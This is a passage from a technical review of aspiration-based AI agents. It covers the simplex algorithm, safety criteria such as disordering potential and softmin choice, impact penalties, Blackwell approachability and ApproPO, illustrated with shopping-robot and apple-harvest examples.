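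In the fruit example, suppose $x$ = (4.5, 4.5) and the first direction is "more oranges". The first policy goes to the wholesaler and adds six oranges, which gives (11, 5). The opposite direction leads to the corner shop and four apples, which gives (0, 4). The third direction is almost straight towards more apples and leads to the wholesaler and six extra apples, which gives (5, 11). These three points surround $x$, so the search stops after the minimum of three trials. However, their triangle contains only about a third of the household's square. The method only requires the simplex to contain $x$, not the rest of the aspiration, so the agent can lose much of its freedom before it acts.

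The procedure is also a heuristic. Working backwards gives the best policy for a weighted sum of metrics because the expected sum for the whole task is built up from the sums for its parts, but angles can't be built up this way. Dima and colleagues argue that the search never finds the same Total twice in a row, but they could not prove any limit on the number of trials.

They offer a comparison instead. Suppose the policies' Totals lay in completely random directions around $x$. A result in geometry by J. G. Wendel gives the probability that the first $k$ of them all lie on one side of some line or plane through $x$, and so fail to surround it:

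$$f(k)=2^{1-k}\sum_{\ell=0}^{d-1}\binom{k-1}{\ell}.$$

With two metrics, three random points fail with probability 3/4 and four with probability 1/2. The average number of trials is exactly $2d+1$, which is 5 for two metrics and 17 for eight. A search that deliberately looks on the opposite side should need fewer trials.

To test this, the team generated random decision trees with ten steps. Each state had two actions and each action two possible next states, so a tree had 4¹⁰ endings, or about a million. The Deltas were random numbers between 0 and 1, and the target was a Total of 5 in every metric. The team ran 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics from one to eight, and the average number of trials was below $2d+1$ in all eight cases. Two actions per state make the search harder, because the policy it finds often deviates a good deal from the intended direction.

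From this, Dima and colleagues conjecture that the number of trials grows only in proportion to the number of metrics, at least in well-behaved random environments. But the target of 5 was an easy one. With ten Deltas that average one half, a typical policy gets a Total of 5, so other policies' Totals lie on every side of the target. For a target near the edge of the feasibility set, most Totals lie on one side, and the search could take much longer.

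The result also depends on the units. Measuring money in cents instead of euros stretches one axis by a factor of 100 and changes the angles, so the search may settle on different reference policies. However, the guarantee still holds, and changing the units does not affect the geometric parts of the algorithm.

### How much computation it takes

Each backward calculation takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions (combinations of a state, an action and a next state). The total preparation time also depends on the number of trials, for which there is only the conjecture.

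If the aspiration is itself a simplex, choosing an action during the task provably takes time of order $d^4|\mathcal A|L$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $L$ measures the numerical precision. Updating the aspiration after the action provably takes time of order $d^3L$. Neither time depends on the number of states.

For other shapes, the bound grows with the number of corners, which weakens the paper's claim of polynomial growth in the number of metrics. The most natural instructions give a separate range for each of the $d$ metrics, and these ranges form a box with $2^d$ corners. With ten metrics, a box has 1,024 corners, while a simplex has 11. The two-sided limits on event probabilities also form boxes. A user with many metrics could replace the box with a simplex inside it, but this would exclude some acceptable outcomes.

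The algorithm draws its candidates before it calculates their probabilities, so it never calculates each action's overall probability. Some rules for choosing candidates require these overall probabilities because they take the agent's own later behaviour into account. Going through every combination of candidates would be slow, because five actions and two metrics already allow up to 5⁴ = 625 combinations. In a supplement, Dima and colleagues give a variant that first averages the action-aspirations within each direction and then solves a single linear program. The computation required grows only in proportion to the number of actions.

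### Clipping, and a run on a grid

The supplement also describes clipping as an alternative to shrinking. When a copy of the aspiration sticks out of a simplex, the agent can cut off the part that sticks out. On the busy day at the market, shrinking halves the sides of the square and leaves a quarter of its area, while clipping removes only two corners and leaves 13/16. The agent keeps more freedom, and the guarantee still holds because the clipped set is part of the copy.

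The drawback is that clipping has turned the square into a hexagon. Each step can add up to $d+1$ sides, and the agent has to recalculate the corners every time. After many steps, it could face the same kind of complexity that the simplices were meant to avoid. Dima and colleagues therefore expect clipping to be slower, though they have not analysed it formally.

A video that accompanies the paper follows one run of the shrinking version. The agent starts in the middle of a five-by-five grid and has ten steps. In each step it moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put, then adds the two random numbers assigned to the cell it ends on to its two Totals. The aspiration is a square, and the shrinking schedule reduces its area evenly. In this run it shrank smoothly to a point, which was still inside the original square once the team had added the Deltas collected so far, so the agent's actual Totals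 met the target. The theorem guarantees this only for the average over many runs, and a single run can't show how often it happens. Anyone who wants to find out can start from the team's Python programs in Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Code for ADT2024 paper* (2024).

### Where the algorithm stops working

The robot at the market aims for little more than one apple on a busy day, and the normal days make up for it. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) criticises guarantees of this type because they hold only from the starting point. A policy can keep its expected cost within budget and still behave unacceptably after certain events, since low costs elsewhere balance the high ones. The paper's example is a robot that reaches a narrow passage near people, where the risk of a collision may be high even though it was low when the robot set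 out.

They therefore give each state its own limit on the cost still to come, which must hold whatever happened before. An agent may then need to remember the past. Suppose a process starts in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to a third state, where one action earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The limit is 0 for the first starting state and 1 for the other two states. An agent that considers only its current state can never take the action, because doing so would break the first starting state's limit. An agent that remembers where it started can take the action when it started in the second state, and so earn the reward half the time.

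Like Dima and colleagues' agent, Gan and Mandal's stores a single target vector, here a reward and a cost. At each step it splits the target into action probabilities and new targets for the possible next states. Later rewards and costs count for less, so the model can contain cycles, which the simplex algorithm rules out. The method approximates the achievable sets instead of replacing them with triangles. It finds, in polynomial time, a policy whose reward is within a chosen margin of the best possible and which exceeds each limit by at most another chosen margin. It looks for the policy with the highest reward within the limits, so the agent is still a maximiser. However, the splitting step works for any achievable target, so a designer could give the agent a moderate one.

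For event probabilities in a known model, an older method by Etessami and colleagues also handles cycles. It uses linear programming to decide whether any policy meets a list of probability limits, and to produce one if it exists, in time polynomial in the size of the model. It can also approximate the trade-off curve to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time, so feasibility sets are intractable only if they must be exact. But the method produces a complete policy before the task begins, whereas the agent of Dima and colleagues can wait until it reaches a state to choose among the acceptable actions there, using whatever criteria its designer prefers.

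All three methods need a correct model of the environment and have to go through all of its states at least once. The grid has only 25 squares and ten steps, and even the random trees, with about a million endings, are tiny compared with a robot's surroundings. The simplex algorithm needs only the values of a few fixed policies from the model, so an agent could in principle estimate these by trial and error, though the guarantee would then depend on how accurate the estimates were.

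Dividing a large task into smaller ones is another way to reduce the number of states. Dima and colleagues suggest a hierarchy in which a higher level makes a rough plan and gives each subtask to a lower level as an aspiration set. For example, the higher level could decide that dinner requires about four oranges and four apples, and leave the choice of shop to the lower level. Because the expected result of each subtask is known to lie in its set, the higher level can plan without knowing how the lower level will proceed. The overall goal may even be to maximise something. The lower levels would then work moderately towards subtasks that a maximiser had chosen, and a flaw in the maximiser's objective could still do harm through the choice of subtasks.

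## Choosing among the acceptable actions

The simplex algorithm does not specify which actions become candidates, so the designer can choose a cautious rule for picking them. SatisfIA gives this freedom as a reason to set targets instead of maximising. A target is usually easier to reach than a maximum, so the agent can choose a safer way to do the task.

### How much freedom a target leaves

A policy is a list of probabilities, so each policy is a point in a space. The small shopping trip needs three numbers: the probability $w$ of walking, the probability $b$ of taking the bus, and the probability $m$ of buying a second pack at the market. The possible combinations fill a three-dimensional block. With three apples in a pack, the expected number of apples is

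$$3\,(w+\tfrac23 b)(1+m).$$

Only one point in the block, $w=m=1$, gives the maximum of 6 apples. The points that give exactly 2.5 apples form a curved surface, which has no volume. The points that give between 2 and 3 apples fill about 35 per cent of the block.

The SatisfIA team makes this argument for tasks of any size. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a policy, a maximiser typically has only one policy to choose from. An exact target leaves a set of acceptable policies with $n-1$ dimensions, and a target range leaves a set with $n$ dimensions. Large tasks have many states and actions, so $n$ is large and a few targets hardly reduce the choice. But the argument is only about how many policies are acceptable, and doesn't show that any of them is safe.

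To find the safe actions among the acceptable ones, the team relies on another working hypothesis, that some general measures of risk are useful in almost any task and require no detailed account of human values. These could include how random or novel the agent's behaviour is, how much it changes its surroundings, and how drastically it could change them. The team compares these measures very roughly to advice such as "be patient" or "be modest".

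### A week's harvest

The team uses an example to show how simple measures of this kind can go wrong. A robot has seven days to come home with 14 apples. Each day it can harvest or eat up to six. No outcome is random, so its target for the remaining days is always the number of apples it still lacks. An obvious moderate plan is to harvest two apples a day.

One way to discourage extreme behaviour is to penalise aspirations near the end of an action's feasibility interval. If the robot harvests $a$ apples on the first day, the Total for the week can be anything from $a-36$ to $a+36$. The middle of this interval is $a$, and the penalty is the squared distance of the target from the middle, relative to half the interval's width:

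$$\left(\frac{14-a}{36}\right)^2.$$

This is smallest when $a$ is as large as possible, so the robot harvests six apples. The next day it still needs eight, and six is again the best choice. On the third day it harvests the last two, and then it rests.

Another way is to penalise extreme Deltas, with a penalty of $(a/6)^2$. The robot then does nothing for the first four days, because it can still catch up later. Resting on the fifth day would leave it with at most 12 apples, so it harvests two that day and six on each of the last two days.

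The team also adds the two penalties together and finds that the robot still begins with six apples, but this calculation leaves out the scaling that keeps each penalty between 0 and 1. With the scaling, the robot rests on the first day and harvests most of the apples at the end.

| What the robot minimises each day | Apples on days 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Penalty on extreme aspirations | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
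| Penalty on extreme Deltas | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| Sum of both, without scaling | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more |
| Sum of both, with scaling | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 5 |

The scaled sum at least avoids the maximum of six, so the team's example is a little less damning than it appears. But none of the four rules leads to two apples a day. The team attributes this to the rules being based only on the next step, without accounting for what the robot will have to do later. This seems right, because if the robot adds up the penalty on Deltas over the whole week, the plan with the smallest total penalty is two apples every day.

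### Criteria that look further ahead

A farsighted criterion takes later steps into account. The agent can often calculate it by working backwards from the end of the task, much as it calculates expected Totals.

One example is the variance of the Total, which measures how well the agent does the task rather than how safe it is, since most users would like the Total to vary little between runs. A quick substitute is to prefer actions whose action-aspiration is close to the state-aspiration, but this can mislead, as the bus example showed for a target of 2.5 apples. For several metrics, Dima and colleagues suggest measuring closeness by the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point of one set to the nearest point of the other.

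The exact calculation keeps track of the average squared Total, $M$. For one metric,

$$M(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[\delta^2+2\delta\,V(s')+M(s')\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{Var}(s,a)=M(s,a)-Q(s,a)^2,$$

where $V$, $Q$ and $M$ describe the agent's own behaviour from that point on. The bracket comes from squaring the sum of the next Delta and everything after it. If the robot takes the bus and reaches the market, it buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs otherwise, so the average square there is ¾ · 9 + ¼ · 36 = 15.75. The bus gets there two times in three, so $M$ = 10.5 and the variance is 10.5 − 2.5² = 4.25. If the robot walks, it always buys one pack, and the variance is 0.

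This calculation depends on how the agent will act later, so the agent needs the variant of the simplex algorithm that computes the probabilities of all actions. It may also have to repeat the calculation for the same state many times, because its aspiration in that state can depend on how it got there. With several metrics, the formula adds up their variances, so the result depends on the units. For example, measuring money in cents instead of euros makes its variance 10,000 times as large.

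Another farsighted criterion is the expected distance between the final state and the initial state. Among the policies that bring home enough apples, it favours those that leave everything else as it was. Someone has to define a distance that ignores differences that don't matter, such as the time of day. The criterion also counts changes that other people make during the task, so a robot could undo them, unasked, to reduce the distance.

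If the agent has a default policy, perhaps learned from people doing similar tasks, it can also try to stay close to that policy. Dima and colleagues measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single step, an action $a$ contributes $\log(\hat p/\pi^0(a))$, where $\pi^0(a)$ is its probability under the default policy and $\hat p$ is a guess at the agent's probability of taking it. A guess is needed because the agent scores the actions before computing their probabilities. With $d$ metrics there are $d+2$ candidates, so they suggest $\hat p=1/(d+2)$.

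In the household shopping record used for the quantilizer, people walked on 60 per cent of days, took the bus on 35 per cent and stayed at home on 5 per cent. With a guess of $\hat p=1/3$, the scores are −0.59 for walking, −0.05 for the bus and 1.90 for staying at home. The guess is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the comparison. An action that people never take has an infinite score, which rules it out. Like a quantilizer, this criterion needs a trustworthy record of behaviour.

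Dima and colleagues also mention learning as a criterion, which is unrelated to caution. If the world model is imperfect, the agent could prefer actions that are likely to teach it something.

### Disordering potential

The paper's most distinctive criterion is disordering potential, which concerns what the agent could do if it malfunctioned or wanted to cause trouble. A state's disordering potential is the greatest unpredictability that any policy could produce from that state. Dima and colleagues measure unpredictability by Shannon entropy, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the possible sequences of future states, where $p$ is the probability of a sequence. The entropy is 0 if only one sequence is possible and $\log n$ if $n$ sequences are equally likely.

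The paper calculates the potential $H$ backwards. It is 0 in a terminal state. For an action, it is the average over the possible next states:

$$H(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[-\log p(s'\mid s,a)+H(s')\bigr].$$

For a state, the calculation looks for the action probabilities $p_a$ that maximise $\sum_a p_a\,[H(s,a)-\log p_a]$. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another makes no difference, so $H(s,a)-\log p_a$ must be the same for every action. This means that $p_a$ is proportional to $e^{H(s,a)}$, and substituting it back gives

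$$H(s)=\log\sum_a e^{H(s,a)}.$$

Suppose the agent is in a room with one exit, and the task ends when it leaves. Then $H=\log e^0=0$. If the room has three exits to different places, $H=\log(1+1+1)=\log 3$, or about 1.10. If each exit leads to another room with three exits, $H=\log 9$. When nothing depends on chance, $e^H$ is the number of sequences of actions the agent could carry out.

The formula also includes the unpredictability of the agent's choice of action, even when that choice has no effect on what happens. This is a flaw, because the definition concerns sequences of states. Suppose a room has two buttons that both open the same door. The agent will end up behind that door whichever button it presses, so the entropy of the future states is 0, but the formula gives $\log(1+1)=\log 2$. If the agent passes through ten such rooms in a row, the formula gives $10\log 2$, the same as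 for a situation with 1,024 different endings. The same error occurs to a lesser degree when actions have overlapping results.

A corrected version would work out how likely each next state is under a given mix of actions, then maximise the entropy of the next state plus the average potential after it. The agent could still calculate this backwards, but in general each state would require a small numerical optimisation instead of a single formula. When each action has only one possible result, the agent can simply count all actions with the same result as one action.

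Even a corrected version measures unpredictability, not harm. A state with only one way forward, which leads to disaster, has a potential of 0, while a state with three harmless ways forward has a potential of log 3. The criterion also counts chance events that the agent can't influence. If the model records how many packs the robot brings home, walking has a potential of log 2, because the robot can return with one pack or two. The bus has a potential of log 3, because it may also be late. Dima and colleagues loosely connect the criterion with power-seeking, but that doesn't show that it reduces power-seeking.

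The project's software includes a cruder measure of what the agent could do. The SatisfIA project's *webppl-agents-satisfia*, a code library for agents with one metric, defines "power" as the squared width of the interval of Totals still within reach. For the robot that wants 2.5 apples, this measure and the others give conflicting advice:

| Criterion (lower is better) | Walk | Bus | Stay at home |
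|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the state-aspiration, scaled | 0.01 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Variance of the Total | 0 | 4.25 | 0 |
| Departure from the household's habits, first step | −0.59 | −0.05 | 1.90 |
| Disordering potential | 0.69 | 1.10 | 0 |
| "Power" (squared width of the action's interval) | 9 | 4 | 0 |

Staying at home looks safest on three criteria and worst on the other two, and it brings no apples. Walking has a lower disordering potential than the bus but more "power". A designer therefore needs a way to combine the criteria.

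### Softmin choice

The simplest way to combine the criteria is to multiply each by a weight, add up the results, and choose the action with the lowest sum. Dima and colleagues advise against choosing the lowest sum, because they regard the unintended effects of optimisation as a source of danger, and minimising a safety score is also optimisation. They add that random choice can itself be a safety measure, because a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. This second reason is hard to reconcile with Heitzig's objection to quantilizers, which was that harmful options may not be rare.

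One proposal is a softmin choice, in which the agent draws action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta L(a)}$, where $L(a)$ is the action's combined score, often called its loss. When $\beta=0$, all actions are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows, the choice approaches strict minimisation of the loss.

The agent uses this rule to draw its candidates, and the aspiration then determines the probability of taking each one, which can produce surprising results. Suppose the robot wants 2.5 apples and uses only the disordering potential. Its under-achieving candidate is either staying at home or the bus, and its over-achieving candidate is either walking or the bus. With $\beta=1$, it draws staying at home with probability 3/4 and walking with probability 3/5. But if either candidate is the bus, the robot takes the bus for certain, because the bus meets the aspiration on its own.

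| $\beta$ | Walk | Bus | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 75% | 4% |
| 1 | 38% | 55% | 8% |
| 5 | 73% | 12% | 15% |
| Strict minimisation | 83% | 0% | 17% |

With $\beta=1$, the robot takes the bus more than half the time, even though the bus has the worst score of the three. To know how cautious the agent is, a designer has to look at these final probabilities, not just the softmin formula.

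A good value for $\beta$ depends on the scale of the losses. The team suggests setting $\beta=\eta/(L_{\max}-L_{\min})$, so that the best action is always $e^\eta$ times as likely as the worst in a given draw. The drawback is that this ratio stays the same whether the worst action is slightly worse than the others or catastrophic. Suppose $\eta=\log 10$, which makes the best action ten times as likely as the worst. If nine actions are equally safe and the tenth is a disaster, the agent draws the tenth with probability 1/91. If it makes such a choice a hundred times and carries out each draw, the chance of at least one disaster is about 67 per cent.

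### Filters and limited trade-offs

Filtering deals with this problem by removing the worst actions before the draw. For example, the agent could keep only the actions whose loss on one criterion is in the lowest tenth of the range between the best and worst values. It would then filter the remaining actions by another criterion, and choose among those left using a softmin on the last criterion. Good scores on the other criteria can't bring back an action that the first filter removed.

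The order of the filters matters because the first one can remove most of the actions before the others apply. The safety filter only compares the available actions with each other, so it keeps the least dangerous ones even when all are dangerous, and it may discard most of them over trivial differences when all are almost equally safe.

A weighted sum has the opposite problem, because a good score on one criterion can make up for any bad score on another. The team suggests a formula that economists use to describe how far one input to production can replace another. If each loss $L_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and the weights $b_i$ add up to 1, the combined loss is

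$$L=1-\Bigl(\sum_i b_i(1-L_i)^\rho\Bigr)^{1/\rho}.$$

With $\rho=1$, $L$ is the ordinary weighted sum. As $\rho$ becomes more negative, $L$ approaches the largest individual loss, and in the limit no trade-offs between losses remain.

Suppose one action has losses of 0 and 0.8 on two equally important criteria, and another has a loss of 0.5 on both. With $\rho=1$, the combined losses are 0.4 and 0.5, so the lopsided action looks better. With $\rho=-1$, they are 0.67 and 0.5, so the balanced action looks better. The formula does not determine which $\rho$ the designer should use.

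### An incomplete list of dangers

All of these methods need a list of criteria, and the list may be incomplete, as the SatisfIA team itself points out. A designer might combine many plausible criteria into a loss and believe that it measures safety, when it is another misspecified objective. An agent that strictly minimised this loss could do harm in whatever way the designer forgot, much as a maximiser sacrifices the attributes that its proxy omits. The team replies that the agent should never strictly minimise the combined loss and should keep its choices sufficiently random.

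If a softmin choice makes the best of $n$ actions at most $e^\eta$ times as likely as the worst, then no action has a probability above $e^\eta/n$, which is $e^\eta$ times its probability under a uniform draw. By the argument Taylor used for quantilizers, the expected harm from a forgotten danger is then at most $e^\eta$ times what it would be under the uniform draw. With $\eta=\log 10$, the factor is 10.

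The reply is therefore partly convincing, but the bound is weaker than a quantilizer's because it compares the agent with a uniform draw from the available actions rather than with trusted behaviour. The bound also covers only a single draw. An agent draws at least two candidates at each step, and the factor in the bound can multiply from step to step, as it does when an agent quantilizes each step separately.

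More randomness makes the agent less dependent on the list, but also more likely to take actions that the list correctly marks as dangerous. There is little evidence so far on how to balance these effects in practice. Dima and colleagues define their criteria but don't test whether the criteria make an agent safer.

### Impact penalties for maximisers

Researchers have also tried to make maximisers cautious by adding a penalty to the reward. A well-known example is attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2020. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other things the agent might be asked to do. The agent then pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could do them. As Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, present the method, the agent maximises

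$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)},$$

where $R$ is the reward, $Q_i$ is the most the agent could achieve on auxiliary reward $i$, and $a_0$ is a baseline action such as doing nothing. Increases count as well as decreases, so the agent also pays for gaining new abilities. The idea is that an action with large effects on many auxiliary goals probably has a large effect on what people really want.

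Suppose that after doing nothing, a robot could achieve 10 on one auxiliary goal and 5 on another. A shortcut earns a reward of 1 but ruins the second goal, so the penalty is 5/15 = 1/3. A detour earns 0.8 and changes nothing. With $\lambda=1$, the shortcut is worth 0.67 and the robot takes the detour. With $\lambda=0.5$, the shortcut is worth 0.83 and the robot takes it. The robot also takes the shortcut with $\lambda=1$ if the shortcut's reward rises to 2.

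If an agent maximises reward, a large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. An agent with an aspiration doesn't make this trade, because it gains nothing from apples beyond its target. Heitzig considers attainable utility preservation a promising safety criterion for aspiration agents too, so the approaches differ more in how they use a measure of impact than in how they measure it.

Overman and Bayati list three limitations of the original method: it requires the agent to calculate the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, it offers no principled way to choose $\lambda$, and it gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs. Their own method replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models or simple rules. It raises $\lambda$ after each undesirable outcome and lowers it after safe ones, so that the long-run rate of undesirable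 outcomes stays at or below a level the user sets. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the observed rates were close to the chosen levels. Because the method adjusts $\lambda$ after outcomes occur, it suits frequent, minor failures better than a disaster that can happen only once.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, train agents with separate rewards for performance and for avoiding side effects. In one of their test environments, the agent can reach its goal in six moves by leaving doors open, in eight by closing them behind it, or in ten by walking around. The designers want it to take the eight-move route. An earlier method first brings the side-effect reward up to a threshold and then maximises performance.

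Smith and colleagues replace the threshold with a curve that turns a gain of $x$ into $\log(1+x)$ and a loss of $x$ into $1-e^x$, then add the results. A loss of 3 on one objective becomes about −19, and offsetting it would take a gain of nearly 200 million on another. This version learned faster than the threshold method, but it wasn't necessarily safer. Smith and colleagues also warn against looking only at the worst objective, as the team's formula does when $\rho$ is very negative. With dozens of objectives, almost every action does badly on at least one, so the agent would usually do nothing.

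Methods also differ in whether the task or the side effects take priority. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a theoretical paper on neural networks that learn to care for someone, describes a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that puts the task first. The agent reduces side effects as far as it can without losing more than a set amount of performance. The paper reverses this order, so the agent must first keep the person it cares for from harm and may pursue its own objective only within that limit. It also notes that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, which may differ from those of the people affected.

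The aspiration algorithms also put the task first. Their safety criteria only influence which candidates the agent draws, and the agent must meet the aspiration regardless. If every action that could bring the average up to the target is dangerous, the agent will still take one. A user who wants a firm limit on the probability of a specific harm has to make that limit part of the aspiration. The agent can then detect before it starts if no policy meets all the targets.

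## Learning a policy that meets targets

An agent needs a model of its surroundings to tell in advance that no policy meets its targets. Without a model, it has to learn from experience what its actions lead to. Most algorithms for learning this way are made for agents that maximise a reward, and researchers who want an agent to meet targets have usually built on those algorithms.

### Steering a running average

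Suppose a thermostat has to keep the average temperature of a room between 19 and 21 degrees over a long period. Depending on the weather, the cooler brings the room to between 12 and 16 degrees, and the heater brings it to between 24 and 28. The thermostat keeps track of the average so far. It cools when the average is above 21, heats when it is below 19, and can do either in between. The room is never at 20 degrees, but the average ends up in the range whatever the weather. *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning* (Mannor and Shimkin, 2004) uses an example like this to introduce approachability, a theory that David Blackwell published in 1956.

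With several metrics, the average so far is a point $x$, and the target is a convex set $T$. In each round the agent acts, an opponent acts at the same time, and the agent receives one payoff for each metric. The opponent stands for anything the agent can't predict, such as the weather. Let $C$ be the point of $T$ nearest to $x$, and let $u$ be the direction from $x$ to $C$. Blackwell's condition is that the agent has some way of acting whose expected payoff $g$ satisfies

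$$(g-C)\cdot u\ge 0$$

whatever the opponent does. To picture this with two metrics, draw a line through $C$ at right angles to the path from $x$ to $C$. On average, the next payoff must land on that line or beyond it. If the agent can manage this from every point outside $T$, its average converges to $T$.

A short calculation shows why. Let $d_n$ be the distance between the average and $T$ after $n$ rounds, and let $B$ be the largest possible distance between a single payoff and $C$. The new average is a weighted mean of the old one, with weight $n/(n+1)$, and the new payoff, with weight $1/(n+1)$. Squaring its distance from $C$ gives

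$$\mathbb E\bigl[(n+1)^2d_{n+1}^2\bigr]\le n^2d_n^2+B^2,$$

because Blackwell's condition ensures that the mixed term in the square is never positive on average. Over $n$ rounds the right-hand side grows to at most $nB^2$, so the typical distance is at most $B/\sqrt n$.

For convex targets the condition is also necessary. It then means that for every fixed way the opponent might behave, the agent would have a reply whose average lies in the target. The agent doesn't need to know which behaviour it faces, because it can tell from the running average which way to adjust.

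This guarantee concerns the average over one long run, whereas the SatisfIA algorithms control the expected Total of a single task. The steering agent looks back at its results, so it can correct for surprises. The shopping robot that misjudged the bus's punctuality ended up with 1.875 apples on average instead of 2.5. If a steering robot had to average between 2 and 3 apples, it would notice that its average had fallen below 2 and start buying two packs, which brings 3 apples per trip even if the bus arrives only half the time. Overman and Bayati's safety method similarly tightens a penalty after bad outcomes and loosens it after good ones.

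### Learning how to steer

Blackwell assumes that the agent knows what its actions lead to. Mannor and Shimkin drop this assumption and also let the agent's situation change from step to step, as in a Markov decision process. Their first algorithm approximates the set of all possible steering directions with a finite number of directions and assigns an ordinary reward-learning algorithm to each. The reward for direction $u$ is the component of the payoff along $u$. Whenever the system returns to a certain reference state, the agent checks its average payoff. If the average is outside the target, the agent uses the learner whose direction is closest to the direction from the average to the target, and follows it until the next return. If the average is inside the target, the agent can take any action.

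To come within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target with $k$ metrics, the algorithm may need a number of directions proportional to $(1/\varepsilon)^k$. Halving $\varepsilon$ then multiplies the number by 4 for two metrics and by 1,024 for ten. A second algorithm avoids this growth by training one learner at a time for whichever direction the agent currently needs, but it may have to start learning again whenever the direction changes. Mannor and Shimkin also describe a version for an agent that already has a few policies and only has to learn which of them steers best.

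They tested the first algorithm on a simulated greenhouse, where the acceptable humidity depends on the temperature and the weather acts as an opponent, pushing both out of range. No fixed policy could guarantee meeting the targets. With only nine directions, the average reached the target region in all three runs shown, each 100,000 steps long, and then stayed mostly along its edge.

The results hold only if the system keeps returning to the reference state, whatever the agent and its opponent do. This assumption suits a greenhouse, but it rules out irreversible damage, which a cautious designer worries about most. For example, plants killed by frost stay dead even if a warm week brings the average temperature back to its target.

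Each learner also maximises the reward it can guarantee in its direction, although Blackwell's condition only requires a payoff on the far side of the line. The thermostat in the example has no gentler option than full heating, but an agent with a wide choice of actions would still learn the most extreme action.

### Maximising within limits

Solving a constrained Markov decision process means finding the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep certain other expected quantities within limits. If the shopping robot gets one unit of reward per apple and may spend at most 25 euros on average, it walks every time and usually buys two packs of fifteen. It then brings home an average of 25 apples for 25 euros, although the household wanted between 19 and 23, because every extra apple within the spending limit adds reward. When the model is known, linear programming finds the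 best policy.

Mannor and Shimkin treat the problem as a series of nested targets. Every target has the same limits but a different minimum reward, and the agent looks for the most demanding one it can approach. They tried this on a queue with room for nine messages, where the agent earns more when the queue is shorter but its average speed is limited. With speed limits of 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, the agent estimated that it could achieve rewards of 3.45, 3.92 and 4.02, which correspond to average queues of about 2.1, 1.2 and 1.0 messages. Raising the limit from 0.65 to 0.75 hardly shortens the queue, but the agent still uses the extra speed because its average settles at the corner of the target, where its speed equals the limit. A user who would accept a queue of two messages could instead set that as a target and leave the agent some choice about when to work.

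### A game between a direction and a learner

Miryoosefi and colleagues study tasks without an opponent, in which the expected sums of several measurements must lie in a convex set. These measurements work like evaluation metrics, except that later measurements count for less. Their algorithm, ApproPO, turns the problem into a game.

Suppose the target set is a cone, meaning that it contains every positive multiple of each of its points. Then there is a set $\Lambda$ of vectors of length at most one such that the distance from any point $z$ to the target is the largest value of $\lambda\cdot z$ over all $\lambda$ in $\Lambda$. Any bounded, closed convex target can be turned into a cone by adding a measurement with a constant value. One player in the game chooses $\lambda$ to make $\lambda\cdot z$ large, while the other chooses a policy to make it small. Each round has three steps.

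1. The first player announces a direction $\lambda_t$.
2. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy $\pi_t$ to maximise the reward $-\lambda_t\cdot z$.
3. The first player measures the policy's average result $\hat z_t$, adds a small multiple of it to $\lambda_t$, and moves to the nearest point of $\Lambda$ if the sum lies outside.

The result after $T$ rounds is a mixed policy that gives each of the $T$ trained policies the same probability.

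Suppose the household wants between 2 and 3 apples on average and a pack contains three. In some rounds the direction rewards apples, and the robot learns to walk and buy two packs. In others it penalises them, and the robot learns to stay at home. If between a third and a half of the policies buy two packs, the mixture meets the target. But each day the robot brings home either six apples or none. This is the coin toss between maximising and minimising that the SatisfIA team rejected.

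Miryoosefi and colleagues also describe a less demanding version of the algorithm, which they use in their experiments. If the only question is whether the target can be met, the policy in each round only has to earn a reward above a certain threshold, not the highest possible reward. For the shopping robot, the test in each round is either "at least 2 apples" or "at most 3". Always buying one pack passes both tests, so the final mixture could consist of that policy alone, but nothing in the algorithm favours it. The learner is still a standard reward maximiser, and the program stops it as soon as its recent average passes the threshold. How moderate the result is depends on where the learner started and how far it overshot.

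### How many rounds it takes

If the target is a feasible cone, the distance between the mixture's expected result and the target is at most

$$\Bigl(\frac{B}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon_1\Bigr)\frac1{\sqrt T}+\varepsilon_0+2\varepsilon_1.$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible size of a single measurement, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\varepsilon_0$ is how far the learner may fall short in each round, and $\varepsilon_1$ is the error in measuring its results. For other bounded convex targets, the bound is similar but has larger constants. More rounds reduce only the first term, so the error from $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_1$ remains.

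The first term falls slowly as the number of rounds $T$ grows. With a perfect learner, measurements of size at most 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, it is $100/\sqrt T$. Guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 would take a million rounds, each of which trains a policy. In practice, the program stops once the running average is close to the target. It also keeps all earlier policies and reuses one if it already passes the test for a new direction.

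Dima and colleagues compare ApproPO with their simplex method. ApproPO may need a number of learning passes proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ to get an error below $\varepsilon$. The simplex method needs passes only to find its reference policies, and their number is conjectured to be proportional to the number of metrics $d$.

The comparison favours the simplex method more than it should. ApproPO's figure is a proven worst case, while the simplex method's is a conjecture about averages, based on simulations of random decision trees. Those simulations calculated each policy's Total exactly from a known model. A learning agent would have to estimate the Totals for every state and action it meets, and a few passes would not remove the errors in its estimates. Apart from the number of passes, the simplex method has the advantage that its agent can weigh risks at every step. ApproPO's agent draws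 a policy and then follows it, so any caution has to be part of the target or the policies.

### A rover among rocks

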